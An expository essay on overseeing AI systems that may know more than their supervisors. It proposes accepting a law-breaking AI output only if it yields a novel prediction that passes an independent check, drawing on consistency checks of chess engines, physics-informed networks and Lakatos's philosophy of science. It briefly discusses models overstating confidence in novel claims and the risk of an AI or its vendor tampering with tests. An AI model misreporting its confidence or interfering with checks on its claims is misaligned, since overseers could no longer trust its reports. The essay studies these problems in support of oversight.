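# Requiring novel testable predictions before accepting an AI output that breaks a domain law

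## What is the proposal, and why not simply enforce the law?

People who supervise an AI system usually check its answers by comparing them with ones they already know to be right. They can also write down rules that every correct answer must obey, and reject any answer that breaks them. A *domain law* is a condition that people in a field say correct answers must satisfy. It can be anything from a truth of logic to a rule of thumb. A *violation* is an AI output that cannot be correct if the stated law holds in that case.

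The proposal is to accept an AI output that breaks a domain law only if it yields new consequences (a prediction, an experiment, a proof) that other people can check without trusting the system. Supervision by rules needs no answer key, so it seems well suited to systems that come to know more than their overseers. But the overseers wrote the rules, and some of what they believe is false, so when such a system breaks a law, either the system or the law may be wrong. Rejecting every violation would mean rejecting discoveries along with mistakes, while accepting violations on the system's word would mean giving up supervision. The case for the proposal depends on what rules can do by themselves, which is a good deal, and on what happens when one of them is wrong.

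### Training on a law instead of answers

Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, showed that a law can stand in for the answers during training. A neural network normally learns from labelled examples: pictures, say, each paired with the right output. Stewart and Ermon dropped the labels and wrote a constraint function $g$ that penalises outputs inconsistent with what people already know about the problem. Training then searches for the network $f$ that minimises

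$$\sum_i g(x_i, f(x_i)) + R(f),$$

where the $x_i$ are the inputs and $R$ expresses a general preference for some functions over others (simpler ones, for example).

In one of their tasks, a laptop webcam filmed a pillow flying through the air, and the network had to output the pillow's height in each frame. Stewart and Ermon trained the network using elementary mechanics instead of labelled heights. Gravity gives a falling object a constant acceleration, so its height over time traces a parabola, with the same curvature for every throw. During training, the network produced heights for five consecutive frames at a time, and a short calculation found the parabola of the required curvature that best fitted them. The penalty was the total distance between the heights and that parabola, and the network was adjusted to shrink it over 65 throws and 602 images. On images outside the training set,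 the outputs had a correlation of 90.1% with heights that the researchers had measured by hand, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels and 12.1% for random output.

An output can obey a law and still be wrong, though. In another task, a network had to locate a person walking across the frame, and the law was that people walk at a constant velocity over short periods. A network that outputs the same position for every frame obeys that law perfectly, since zero is a constant velocity. Training always produced this result until Stewart and Ermon added a reward for outputs that vary and a penalty for outputs outside a fixed range, which allowed the network to learn to find the person.

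The free-fall equation printed in the paper also mistakenly uses $at^2$, with $a = -9.8$ m/s², instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$. A network that satisfied it would output movements twice as large as the real ones. The evaluation could not have caught this, because it measured correlation, which doesn't change when every output is doubled. The mistake does no harm in a demonstration with a pillow, but the network would have learned the wrong law as readily as the right one.

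### Testing with a law

Rules can also test a finished system. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked how anyone could find mistakes in a model whose answers no human is able to grade. Their method uses pairs of conditions that humans can verify: a condition $P$ on the inputs and a condition $Q$ on the answers, such that whenever $P$ holds of some inputs, $Q$ must hold of the true answers to them. Write $a_i$ for the answer that a model gives to the input $x_i$. The model is consistent if its answers meet $Q$ every time the inputs meet $P$:

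$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

Suppose a forecasting model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. It should then have given Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it gave 40% instead, anyone could have known before the first match that at least one of the two numbers was wrong, but not which one.

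Fluri and colleagues ran their main test on chess. Chess programs play far better than any human, so no human can grade a program's evaluation of a difficult position, but an amateur can see that two positions are equivalent. The researchers gave pairs of equivalent positions to Leela Chess Zero, a program that scores a position from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (the player to move wins).

| Change to the position | Why the score should stay the same | Positions tested | Scores differing by more than 0.05 | Scores differing by more than 0.5 |
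|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns or castling | Direction matters only for pawns and castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | The score already assumes best play | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' pieces | The same game with the colours exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

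Large disagreements were rare, but some were errors a beginner could recognise. Rotating or mirroring a board changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chances at 68% and recommended a rook move, then put them at 0% after the move was played. Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find failures found up to nine times more of them than random sampling did. Stockfish, another superhuman program, also failed all the checks in some positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) has since applied the rotation, mirror and colour-swap checks to language models.

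If a rule $Q$ is certain to hold for the true answers and the model's answers violate it, at least one of the model's answers is wrong. A violation doesn't prove an error in any single case if $Q$ only tends to hold. Fluri and colleagues mostly used what they call "hard" rules, which have no exceptions, and accepted that they would find fewer errors that way.

Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) give a very small example in *Bug or not Bug?* of what goes wrong otherwise. They tested a program that adds two whole numbers against the rule that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 must increase the sum. On random pairs of digits, the rule held 99% of the time. It failed for 0 + 0, but the fault was in the rule, since the program's sum should stay at 0.

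Even when a rule has no exceptions, a program that breaks it need not have a bug. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), repeated an earlier study in which Stockfish had given different evaluations to mirror-image positions. Under the original conditions they got the same result. When they used positions from real games and let the program search deeper, most of the violations disappeared, and each of 200 realistic positions they sampled had a search depth beyond which no violations remained. They traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish examines moves, which changes when the board does, and concluded that this was "not a bug, but a feature", meaning that the program was working as its designers intended. That does not contradict Fluri and colleagues, because if two equivalent positions get different numbers,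 at least one of the numbers is wrong. But a program that stops searching early is giving an estimate, and an estimate can be wrong without there being a fault that anyone could repair.

### Four kinds of law

How much a violation proves therefore depends on the kind of law it breaks. Domain laws fall roughly into four kinds. With any of them, the model may be wrong, so the last column lists only the other possible explanations.

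| Kind of law | Example | What a violation can mean, if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Logical truth | The chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not add up to 1 | Somebody applied the law to a case it does not cover, for instance by misreading the question |
| Fundamental physical law | An isolated system keeps the same total energy | The law is false, or the system was not isolated |
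| Approximation valid in one regime | A thrown object follows a parabola | The case lies outside the regime |
| Rule of thumb | Replacing a rook with a queen improves a chess position | The case is an exception, or the rule was never much good |

A *regime* is the range of conditions in which people have tested a law or say that it holds.

Fluri and colleagues wanted rules that were logical truths, because these cannot be false. But errors can enter when a real question is translated into such a rule. One of their checks required a model to give the same probability to an event however it was worded. A language model wrote the different wordings, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They conceded that some might still plausibly describe different events, in which case different probabilities would be correct.

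Fundamental laws have an excellent record, so it is nearly always sensible, though not always right, to bet against an AI output that breaks one. Physicists before 1905 assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Hendrik Lorentz kept that assumption, along with the ether that was supposed to carry light, by proposing that objects shorten as they move through the ether. Albert Einstein abandoned both absolute time and the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that the two theories at first explained the known data about equally well. A supervisor in 1905 who required every output to respect absolute time would have rejected special relativity, and would have found little in the data then available to show that this was a mistake.

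When a law is an approximation, the usual question is whether it covers the case. A parabola is a good approximation for the path of a pillow thrown across a room, but not for that of a feather. The feather only requires a narrower statement of where the simple formula applies, and Newton's mechanics can stay as it is. A subtler case arose in 2026, when a result obtained with an AI model showed that certain scattering amplitudes of gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) are not zero for special arrangements of the particles' momenta, although the standard argument had set them to zero.

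The rule about the rook and the queen comes from the study that Martin and colleagues repeated. It has at least one exception, even though a queen can do everything a rook can do and more. The queen's extra power can leave the opponent without a legal move, which is stalemate, and turn a won game into a draw.

People can also put a law in the wrong row. Fluri and colleagues tested language models with the rule that forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record cannot increase over time. The rule can fail because records can be annulled, even though it seems to follow from the definition of a record as the best time so far. Ben Johnson set a world record of 9.83 seconds in 1987 but later admitted to using steroids. The sport's governing body struck the time out in 1989, and the official record rose to Carl Lewis's 9.92. A forecaster who predicted in 1988 that the 1990 record would be slower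 than 9.83 would have broken the rule and been right.

Duque-Torres and colleagues tried to tell from the violations themselves whether the law or the model is at fault. They ran a program on many random inputs, logged which inputs broke which rules, and had an algorithm look for patterns. If a rule fails on every input, it probably does not apply to that program at all. If it fails only on some easily described set, such as pairs of zeros, that suggests a gap in the rule. These patterns are useful hints, but errors in a program can cluster too, since a faulty branch of code may run only for zeros. Their method therefore still needs a person who knows what addition is to look at the program's answers and decide, and no supervisor can do that for a system that knows more than they do.

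### What it costs to enforce a wrong law

Experiments with physics-informed neural networks suggest that a bad law may not show up in the results when it is enforced. This weakens the argument that enforcement is the cautious choice because established laws are mostly right and a bad one would soon be noticed. A physics-informed network learns to solve a differential equation by taking a point in space and time and outputting a quantity such as the velocity of a fluid there. Its training loss measures how far the outputs are from satisfying the equation (the *residual*) and from matching the boundary and initial conditions. This is almost pure constraint supervision, and people who use these networks tend to read a low loss as evidence that the solution is correct.

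In *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained networks on equations containing a wrong number. One of their test problems was a fluid in a square box whose lid slides sideways. The equation for this problem includes the Reynolds number, which measures the fluid's inertia relative to its viscosity. When they doubled it from 400 to 800, the network reached an average loss of 0.0071, compared with 0.0088 for a network trained on the intended equation. The wrong network therefore looked better by the usual measure, although its solution differed from the other network's by 71%. They then searched for the worst case around a Reynolds number of 100, and found that training at 40 gave a loss of 0.004 and a difference of 128%, which is larger than the difference for an output of zero everywhere.

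These percentages compare one network with another, and the network trained on the intended equation had errors of its own. At a Reynolds number of 100, its velocity differed from a published benchmark by 4.8% in one component and 19.7% in the other. The effect also varied a lot between equations. For Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow, tripling the viscosity changed the solution by only 8%.

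McShannon and Dietrich tried six ways of catching the wrong equation from the inside:

- They computed the network's residual under the intended equation. At a Reynolds number of 100 it was 3.3 times higher than normal, but the signal weakened at higher values, and one has to know what normal is.
- They trained three networks on the same wrong equation and looked for disagreement. The three differed from each other more than they differed from the correct solution.
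- They trained a set of networks at slightly different Reynolds numbers around the intended one. The wrong network disagreed with the set less than the members of the set disagreed among themselves.
- They froze the network and let an optimiser recover the Reynolds number. The optimiser stayed close to whatever value it started from.
- They checked that fluid neither appeared nor vanished inside the box. Wrong networks did worse than correct ones on this at low Reynolds numbers and better at high ones.
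- They compared the loss with that of a correct network. It was 2.7 times higher at a Reynolds number of 100 and lower at 400.

Another check did work in all three systems studied. It keeps the trained network fixed, computes the residual for a range of coefficients, and finds the coefficient that gives the lowest residual. For networks trained at a Reynolds number of 150 but labelled as 100, the residual was lowest between 145 and 155.

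A second paper, McShannon and Dietrich's *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026), replaces the search with a formula. In many equations the residual has the form $A - \nu B$, where $\nu$ is the coefficient in question, $B$ is whatever it multiplies and $A$ is the rest. For Burgers' equation $A = u_t + uu_x$ and $B = u_{xx}$, where $u$ is the velocity and the subscripts mark derivatives. The squared size of the residual, $\|A - \nu B\|^2$, is a quadratic in $\nu$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

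$$\hat{\nu} = \frac{A^\top B}{B^\top B}.$$

Evaluating the network once therefore gives an estimate, $\hat{\nu}$, of the coefficient it learned. The audit flags a network if $\hat{\nu}$ lies more than 2.576 standard errors from the documented value. On Burgers' equation, with an ordinary amount of training, it wrongly flagged 3 of 300 correct networks and caught every network whose coefficient was off by 2% or more.

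The same paper explains that a wrong equation can have the lower loss because reducing the viscosity shrinks one of the terms in the residual, so the same imperfections add less to the loss. It also qualifies the earlier results. In the box at a Reynolds number of 100, and in a third system that describes a substance drifting and spreading through a fluid, the wrong networks had losses up to about four times the normal level, which might have alerted someone. Some of the differences between networks were also noise. For Burgers' equation with the viscosity 50% too high, after ordinary training, the gap between wrong and correct networks was smaller than the gap between correct networks that started from different random weights.

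The audit requires a residual that is linear in the coefficient, and McShannon and Dietrich calibrated it on only one equation. In a problem where the coefficient also shapes the design of the network, putting the same wrong value in both places hid errors of up to 2%. The most important limit here is that the audit only compares the coefficient inside the network with the one in the documentation. It can catch a typing error or an outdated configuration file, but if everyone in the field accepts the wrong coefficient, the two values will match and the network will pass.

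In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) warn that imposing an imperfect equation as an exact constraint pulls the solution towards the wrong physics. They instead keep the equation as a first approximation, $\mathcal{N}_0$, and train a second network, $\mathcal{G}$, to supply what it leaves out, so that $\mathcal{N}_0 + \mathcal{G}$ comes close to the true equation. This substantially reduced the errors on their test problems. If people already have measurements of the system, this seems to me the better option, and I see little reason to enforce the law strictly.

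But it does need the measurements, because without them there is no way to tell a useful correction from an arbitrary one. This makes it hard to judge an output about something nobody has measured yet.

### The rule

In that case somebody has to go and get new evidence, and the proposal makes it the job of the claim to point to where the evidence would be. As a rule:

The proposal is to treat an AI output that violates a stated domain law as an error unless the violation yields a novel prediction that passes an independent check.

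A *novel prediction* is a consequence that people can test without trusting the system, that played no part in building the claim, and that the old law does not lead one to expect. An *independent check* is a test that does not share data, tools or likely errors with the process that produced the claim. In mathematics, a proof that others can verify step by step does the work of the experiment. The rule comes with conditions:

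1. Somebody states the law, its regime and the output precisely enough to show that they really conflict. If the law is a logical truth and it does cover the case, the matter ends here and the output is wrong.
2. The claim and the law lead to different expectations about something that people can test.
3. The prediction is on record before anyone runs the test.
4. The people who run the test do not rely on the system, or on a close relative of it, to tell them how it came out.
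5. If the prediction succeeds, they accept the output within the regime they tested, and restrict or revise the law there. If it fails, or if the claim yields no such prediction, the law stands and nobody acts on the output. An output without a prediction may still be true.

No published text seems to state the whole rule, which combines ideas from several literatures. The idea of overseeing a system through laws comes from constraint supervision and consistency checks. The demand for novelty comes from the philosophy of science, notably from Imre Lakatos. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) recounts his view that a theory makes progress only if it predicts some unexpected fact.

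*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts a hypothesis as scientific only if it has testable consequences. It also warns that a simulation can be internally valid and still give false predictions about nature, and that a successful prediction may also follow from rival hypotheses. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a large trial of a similar approach, in which researchers had an AI system propose scientific laws, derived about five predictions from each, and looked for later papers that bore on them. When the system aimed for novel laws, later papers supported 61% of the predictions they tested if it had worked from the research literature, and 34% if it had worked from the model's memory alone. The laws did not have to contradict anything already established, so the trial covers only part of the rule, but the 34% success rate is a fair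 reason not to take a model's new laws on trust.

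## What counts as a novel prediction, and why require one?

The rule requires a novel prediction because people who already know how an experiment came out can build any number of claims that agree with it, most of them false. Philosophers call fitting a claim to known results *accommodation*, and they have long disagreed about whether prediction deserves more credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that in the 1840s William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance and must therefore be true, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes should impress only the ignorant. An AI system adds another difficulty because its "prediction" may have been in its training data.

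### How Lakatos judged changes to a theory

The best-known version of the requirement comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) tells the story of a physicist who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. The planet strays from that path, but the physicist keeps the laws and suggests that an unknown planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a larger telescope to look for the unknown planet and find nothing, so the physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no dust, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. The physicist can keep adding explanations like these. None of the observations contradicts Newton's laws, because the laws only determine how a planet moves if nothing else is acting on it.

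Lakatos concluded that it makes no sense to judge a theory on its own, and that we should instead judge a *research programme*, a series of theories that share a *hard core* of assumptions. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A programme also has a *protective belt* of other assumptions, such as which bodies exist, how the atmosphere bends light and how instruments work. When an observation conflicts with the theory, scientists change the belt and leave the core alone. They usually have a plan for developing the belt. Newton started with a single point-like planet circling a fixed Sun, then let the Sun move, then added more planets, then gave them size and spin. He must have known that each early version was false.

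Since people can always save the core, what matters is how they save it. Lakatos called a series of theories *theoretically progressive* if each change leads to a prediction of some new and unexpected fact, and *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions also come true. A series that fails on either count is *degenerating*. He did not expect every step to succeed. Each step has to predict something new, but it is enough if a prediction comes true now and then. (He also had a verdict in mind when he designed this test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he wanted a definition of science that would leave Soviet Marxism outside it.)

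He used the term "ad hoc" in three senses, all of them pejorative:

| Sense | What is wrong with the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ad hoc₁ | It predicts nothing new | Molière's doctors explain that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue |
| ad hoc₂ | It predicts something new, but no such prediction has come true | Lorentz's proposal that objects shorten as they move through the ether |
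| ad hoc₃ | It does not fit the programme's plan, even if its predictions come true | Max Planck's 1900 formula for the radiation of hot bodies, which Planck himself found arbitrary |

The plain meaning of the term is ad hoc₁: a change that saves a theory from a contrary fact and predicts nothing new.

Lakatos also set conditions for replacing an old theory $T$ with a new one, $T'$:

1. $T'$ predicts facts that are improbable if $T$ is true, or that $T$ forbids.
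2. $T'$ explains everything that $T$ got right.
3. Some of the new predictions have come true.

If $T$ is a domain law and $T'$ is the claim behind an AI output that breaks it, the proposed rule requires conditions 1 and 3 but not condition 2. An output about a single case can hardly explain three centuries of successful astronomy. A successful prediction therefore overrules the law only in the tested regime, and anyone who wants to replace the law everywhere has to meet condition 2 as well.

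The requirement also applies to people who defend the law. If a supervisor dismisses a violation by supposing that some unnoticed influence caused it, that changes the protective belt, and Lakatos would ask what new fact the change predicts. When two theories conflict, he advised trying to replace one, then the other, then perhaps both, and keeping whichever arrangement gains the most confirmed predictions.

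### Neptune, Vulcan and the Moon

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the path they calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unseen planet was disturbing its orbit, and calculated where that planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory searched near the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within a degree of it.

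Le Verrier then tried the same approach with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun, the *perihelion*, slowly moves round the Sun, and in 1859 he showed that it moves faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier proposed that one or more bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported having seen one cross the face of the Sun, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan before anyone had confirmed it existed. Astronomers searched for it for half a century. Two thought they had found it during the eclipse of 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

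Before anyone searched for them, Neptune and Vulcan were equally credible hypotheses. Le Verrier had arrived at both by the same method, and each preserved Newton's laws and predicted something nobody had seen. In Lakatos's terms both were theoretically progressive, and only a search could show that Neptune was empirically progressive too. A claim should therefore get little credit for making a testable prediction until the prediction passes the test. Le Verrier's success with Neptune was not a safe reason to believe in Vulcan, and an AI system's good record is not a safe reason to believe its next claim.

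Even the discovery of Neptune did not confirm every assumption Adams and Le Verrier used to predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prediction cites the finding that some of these were false. Both, for example, put the planet more than 36 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is 30.

Vulcan was an attempt to save the law of gravitation, but some astronomers tried changing the law instead. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, endorses an objection by the philosopher Alan Musgrave: Newton's followers did not protect the law by decree, as Lakatos claimed, since some of them considered altering it. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance $r$ as $1/r^{2+\delta}$ instead of $1/r^2$, where $\delta$ is a very small number. In a nearly circular orbit, this would push the closest point forward by about $\pi\delta$ radians per revolution.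 Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, so an excess of 43 arcseconds per century comes to 0.104 arcseconds, or $5.0 \times 10^{-7}$ radians, per revolution. That gives

$$\delta \approx \frac{5.0 \times 10^{-7}}{\pi} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-7}.$$

This was pure accommodation, with one adjustable number set to reproduce one known fact. It also gave up an explanation. Allan points out that the inverse-square law made geometric sense to Newtonians, because an influence spreading from a point thins over spheres whose area grows as $r^2$. There is no such geometric reason for an exponent of 2.00000016. But with $\delta$ set to fit Mercury, the altered law also implied a change in the Moon's orbit. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so the closest point of its orbit should have advanced by about 140 extra arcseconds in that time. In the early 1900s Ernest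 Brown calculated the Moon's motion precisely enough to rule that out.

Newton's law survived a challenge from a rival that made a proper prediction, even though the law was wrong. A rival's failure gives people no new reason to give up the law, but it doesn't show that the law is true.

### Three definitions of novelty

Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if it went against what people knew or expected beforehand. By that standard Mercury's perihelion did nothing for Einstein, since astronomers had known about the excess for over fifty years. This is hard to believe, and philosophers have proposed other definitions. The main ones are:

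- Nobody knew the fact when the author built the theory.
- The author did not use the fact to build the theory. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a version of this in 1973, and Lakatos adopted it. John Worrall later argued that what matters is whether the author needed the fact, whatever actually happened.
- The old theory does not lead one to expect the fact. Musgrave suggested this in 1974.

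They give different answers for the same cases:

| Definition | Planets sometimes move backwards (Copernicus, 1543) | Mercury's perihelion (Einstein, 1915) | The Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (Einstein, tested in 1919) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown at the time | No | No | Yes |
| Not used to build the theory | Yes | Yes, according to Zahar | Yes |
| Not expected on the old theory | No, Ptolemy's theory gave it too | Yes | Yes, Newton's theory gives at most half as much |

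The case of Copernicus shows why a fact that everyone knows can still be a real test. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, reproduced the planets' backward motion by having each planet ride on a small extra circle, whose size and speed he chose to match the observations. Copernicus did not need to choose anything. If the Earth and another planet both circle the Sun, the planet will seem to move backwards whenever one overtakes the other. For a planet further out than the Earth, the time $t$ between these episodes is given by

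$$\frac{1}{t} = \frac{1}{T_E} - \frac{1}{T_P},$$

where $T_E$ is the Earth's year and $T_P$ is the planet's. The right-hand side is smaller than $1/T_E$, so $t$ has to be longer than a year. For Mars, which takes 1.88 years to go round the Sun, it is 2.14 years. In a chapter written with Zahar, Lakatos imagines an astronomer under Polish skies so cloudy that nobody there has ever recorded a planet moving backwards. That astronomer could have put the Sun at the centre, worked out the backward motion, and sent someone to the Mediterranean to look.

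Worrall's version depends on which facts an author needs to set the values a theory leaves open. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. One can pass that light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength. The completed theory then fits the bands perfectly, but this is no evidence that light is a wave, because one had to assume that to calculate the wavelength. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that does support the wave theory. Hall's exponent was likewise set using Mercury's orbit, so only something else, such as the Moon's orbit, could test it.

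### When the author is a trained model

In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) imagine a scientist who secretly collects evidence, adjusts a theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" the result already obtained. Most people would call this fraud. A language model can do the same without anybody intending to deceive, because developers train it on much of the published literature, which may already contain the result it seems to predict. This is called training-data contamination, and it affects each definition of novelty differently.

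If "novel" means unknown at the time, the relevant date is the last one on which information could have reached the system, whether through training, later fine-tuning or a search tool. A measurement in the appendix of a forgotten thesis may be unknown to every expert in the field and still have been in the training data. It is therefore safest to require that the result did not yet exist on that date.

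If a "novel" fact is one that wasn't used to produce the claim, there is usually no way to find out whether a fact is novel. Douglas and Magnus observe that even for human scientists, use is harder to establish than a date, and historians still disagree about whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit to develop general relativity. Einstein left letters and notebooks, but nobody can reliably trace a model's output back to the documents that shaped it, and the model's own account would be another output with the same problem. In principle, developers could keep a fact from a model by removing it from the training data. They would also have to remove everything that hints at it, which is difficult for any fact that people considered important. Worrall's version is more practical because people can ignore how the model reached its claim and check whether they can derive the fact from the claim without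 first building the fact into it. They can do this if the claim is a formula, but not if it is only a number.

If "novel" means not expected on the old law, the AI system's training history doesn't matter. Supervisors can calculate what the law predicts and compare. But this test is not sufficient, because the literature is full of known anomalies. Suppose a model trained on everything printed before 1900 announced that Newton's law fails near the Sun, so Mercury's perihelion should gain an extra 43 arcseconds a century. Newton's law doesn't predict this extra advance, but many astronomers had already published the figure, so the model could have taken it from its training data.

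For a trained model, the sensible standard combines two of the definitions. The old law must give no reason to expect the result, and the prediction must be on record before the result exists. This is stricter than what Zahar and Worrall thought human science needed, and it discards some real support from older facts. Douglas and Magnus are gentler on doubtful cases. If it is hard to tell whether someone predicted a fact or accommodated it, they suggest presuming accommodation and giving the fact whatever weight accommodation deserves.

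### A trial with later papers

A *backtest* is a faster substitute for waiting for new experiments. It gives a system only what people knew up to some date and compares its predictions with results published afterwards. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* used a backtest to evaluate AI-proposed laws. The system could read literature published up to June 2025, and the test papers appeared from July to December. The researchers also ran the system with instructions to aim for accurate laws instead of novel ones.

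| | Accurate laws, from memory | Accurate laws, with literature | Novel laws, from memory | Novel laws, with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested predictions that later papers supported | 88% | 90% | 34% | 61% |
| Laws with at least one relevant later paper | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
| Predictions with any relevant evidence | 20% | 24% | 1% | 6% |
| The model's own estimate that its laws were true | 79% | 83% | 67% | 76% |

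The 61% and 34% in the first row count only the predictions that were tested, which were a small fraction of those the system made. Of the predictions it made from novel laws with access to the literature, 94% went untested. The 34% comes from only 34 laws. Counting every untested prediction as a failure would lower the success rates for novel laws to roughly 4% with literature and well under 1% without. That would be too harsh, since an untested prediction may be true, but nobody knows where the real rates lie between these figures and those in the first row. The predictions that other researchers happened to test within six months were also probably the less surprising ones.

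The published rates may be too high. Researchers report positive results more readily than negative ones, so evidence against a prediction is harder to find. Language models both derived the predictions from the laws and judged whether each paper supported them, so the check was not fully independent. The trial also did not establish that the predictions were unexpected. In a separate analysis, language models found most of the novel laws to be new, but compared them with only about 70 papers retrieved for each topic. If a law predicts that some technique will improve a program's performance, and existing theories predict this too, the prediction's success is weak evidence for the law.

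The gap between 61% and 34% may come partly from more recent information rather than from the use of evidence. The model's training data ended in June 2024, so the version without literature had a year less information than the version with it. All the papers were also about artificial intelligence and language processing, where experiments are quick, and the rates may not carry over to chemistry or medicine.

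The row with the model's own estimates is probably the most useful for a supervisor. For accurate laws, the estimates were slightly too low. For novel laws, the model's estimates of the share that would hold were 67% to 76%, well above what later papers supported. A supervisor who relied on the system's confidence would be misled most where its output departs furthest from what people already think.

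### Why a prediction can be worth more

One argument for requiring predictions comes from curve fitting. Suppose ten measurements lie along a straight line, apart from random errors. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through every point exactly, but it will usually do badly on the eleventh, because it has reproduced the errors along with the line. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober based a defence of prediction on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate how well a type of curve $M$ will predict new data:

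$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k.$$

Here $L(M)$ is the best-fitting curve of that type and $k$ is the number of adjustable coefficients. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the curve through all ten points scores $-9.2 - 10 = -19.2$. A straight line that misses the points by typical amounts scores about $-13.2 - 2 = -15.2$, so we should expect it to predict better even though it fits worse.

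Hitchcock and Sober argue only that people who predict new data successfully have probably not overfitted the old data. In their view, it makes no difference who predicted the data and who accommodated them if two people arrive at the same theory, or if anyone can calculate the scores of both theories. A successful prediction is informative when outsiders cannot see how someone built the theory. Douglas and Magnus add that this argument concerns the step from data to a pattern in the data, and does not show that a theory explaining the pattern is true.

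Patrick Maher's argument is about the person who makes the prediction. Suppose Ann watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results, and adds a prediction that the next toss will be heads. Bob predicts all 100 tosses before the first one, gets the first 99 right, and also predicted heads for the last. Their lists and the evidence are identical, but almost anyone would trust Bob's prediction of the last toss more than Ann's.

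Maher explains this by what Bob's success shows about his method. Let $r$ be the probability, before any tosses, that someone has a reliable method, and assume for simplicity that a method is either always right or no better than guessing. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is $2^{-99}$, so after Bob's success

$$P(\text{reliable}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,2^{-99}}.$$

Even if $r$ is one in a trillion, this falls short of 1 by only about two parts in $10^{18}$. Ann's list agrees with the tosses because she copied them, so in her case the probability is still $r$ and her prediction is no better than a guess.

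Marc Lange altered the example so that the coin lands tails, heads, tails, heads, and so on for 99 tosses. Ann's prediction now looks about as good as Bob's, because anyone can see the pattern she is extending. Bob's advantage in the original case depended on nobody being able to see a pattern in the tosses.

Under both arguments, prediction therefore matters most when the reasoning behind a claim is hidden, as it usually is with an AI system. Akaike's formula is little help with a neural network that has billions of parameters, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. In Maher's argument, a correct prediction also counts for more when it is harder to get right by luck. If Bob had called only one toss, his success would only have doubled the odds that he has a reliable method.

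### Where accommodation has worked

The history of science is less favourable to the requirement. The historian Stephen Brush found little sign that physicists judging general relativity gave the bending of starlight extra credit for having been predicted. Many thought the shift in Mercury's perihelion was stronger evidence, because astronomers had failed for decades to explain it, whereas nobody had yet had time to look for other explanations of the bent starlight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on prediction lists a similar finding by Brush about big bang cosmology. It also notes that Brush thought Dmitri Mendeleev's predictions did help to win acceptance for the periodic table, though others dispute this.

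The physicists had a good reason to be impressed by Mercury. In general relativity, the extra advance per revolution is

$$\frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ is the mass of the Sun, $c$ is the speed of light, and $a$ and $e$ describe the size and shape of the orbit. People had measured all of these for other purposes. Putting in the numbers gives 0.104 arcseconds per revolution, or 43 per century. Hall had reached the same figure by adjusting an exponent until it came out right, and Einstein's theory had nothing to adjust.

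Evidence can support a claim well even when the claim was adjusted to accommodate it. In Colin Howson's example, an urn holds an unknown proportion of black tickets. If someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and 600 of the draws are black, the draws strongly support the claim that about 60% of the tickets are black, even though the claim was derived from them. Pekka Syrjänen argued in 2023 that accommodated evidence may be as good as predicted evidence. Finn Dellsén has argued that it can be better, because people who have staked something on a prediction are more likely to tamper with the data. This risk of tampering is a reason to keep an AI system, and the company that sells it, away from the experiment that tests its claim.

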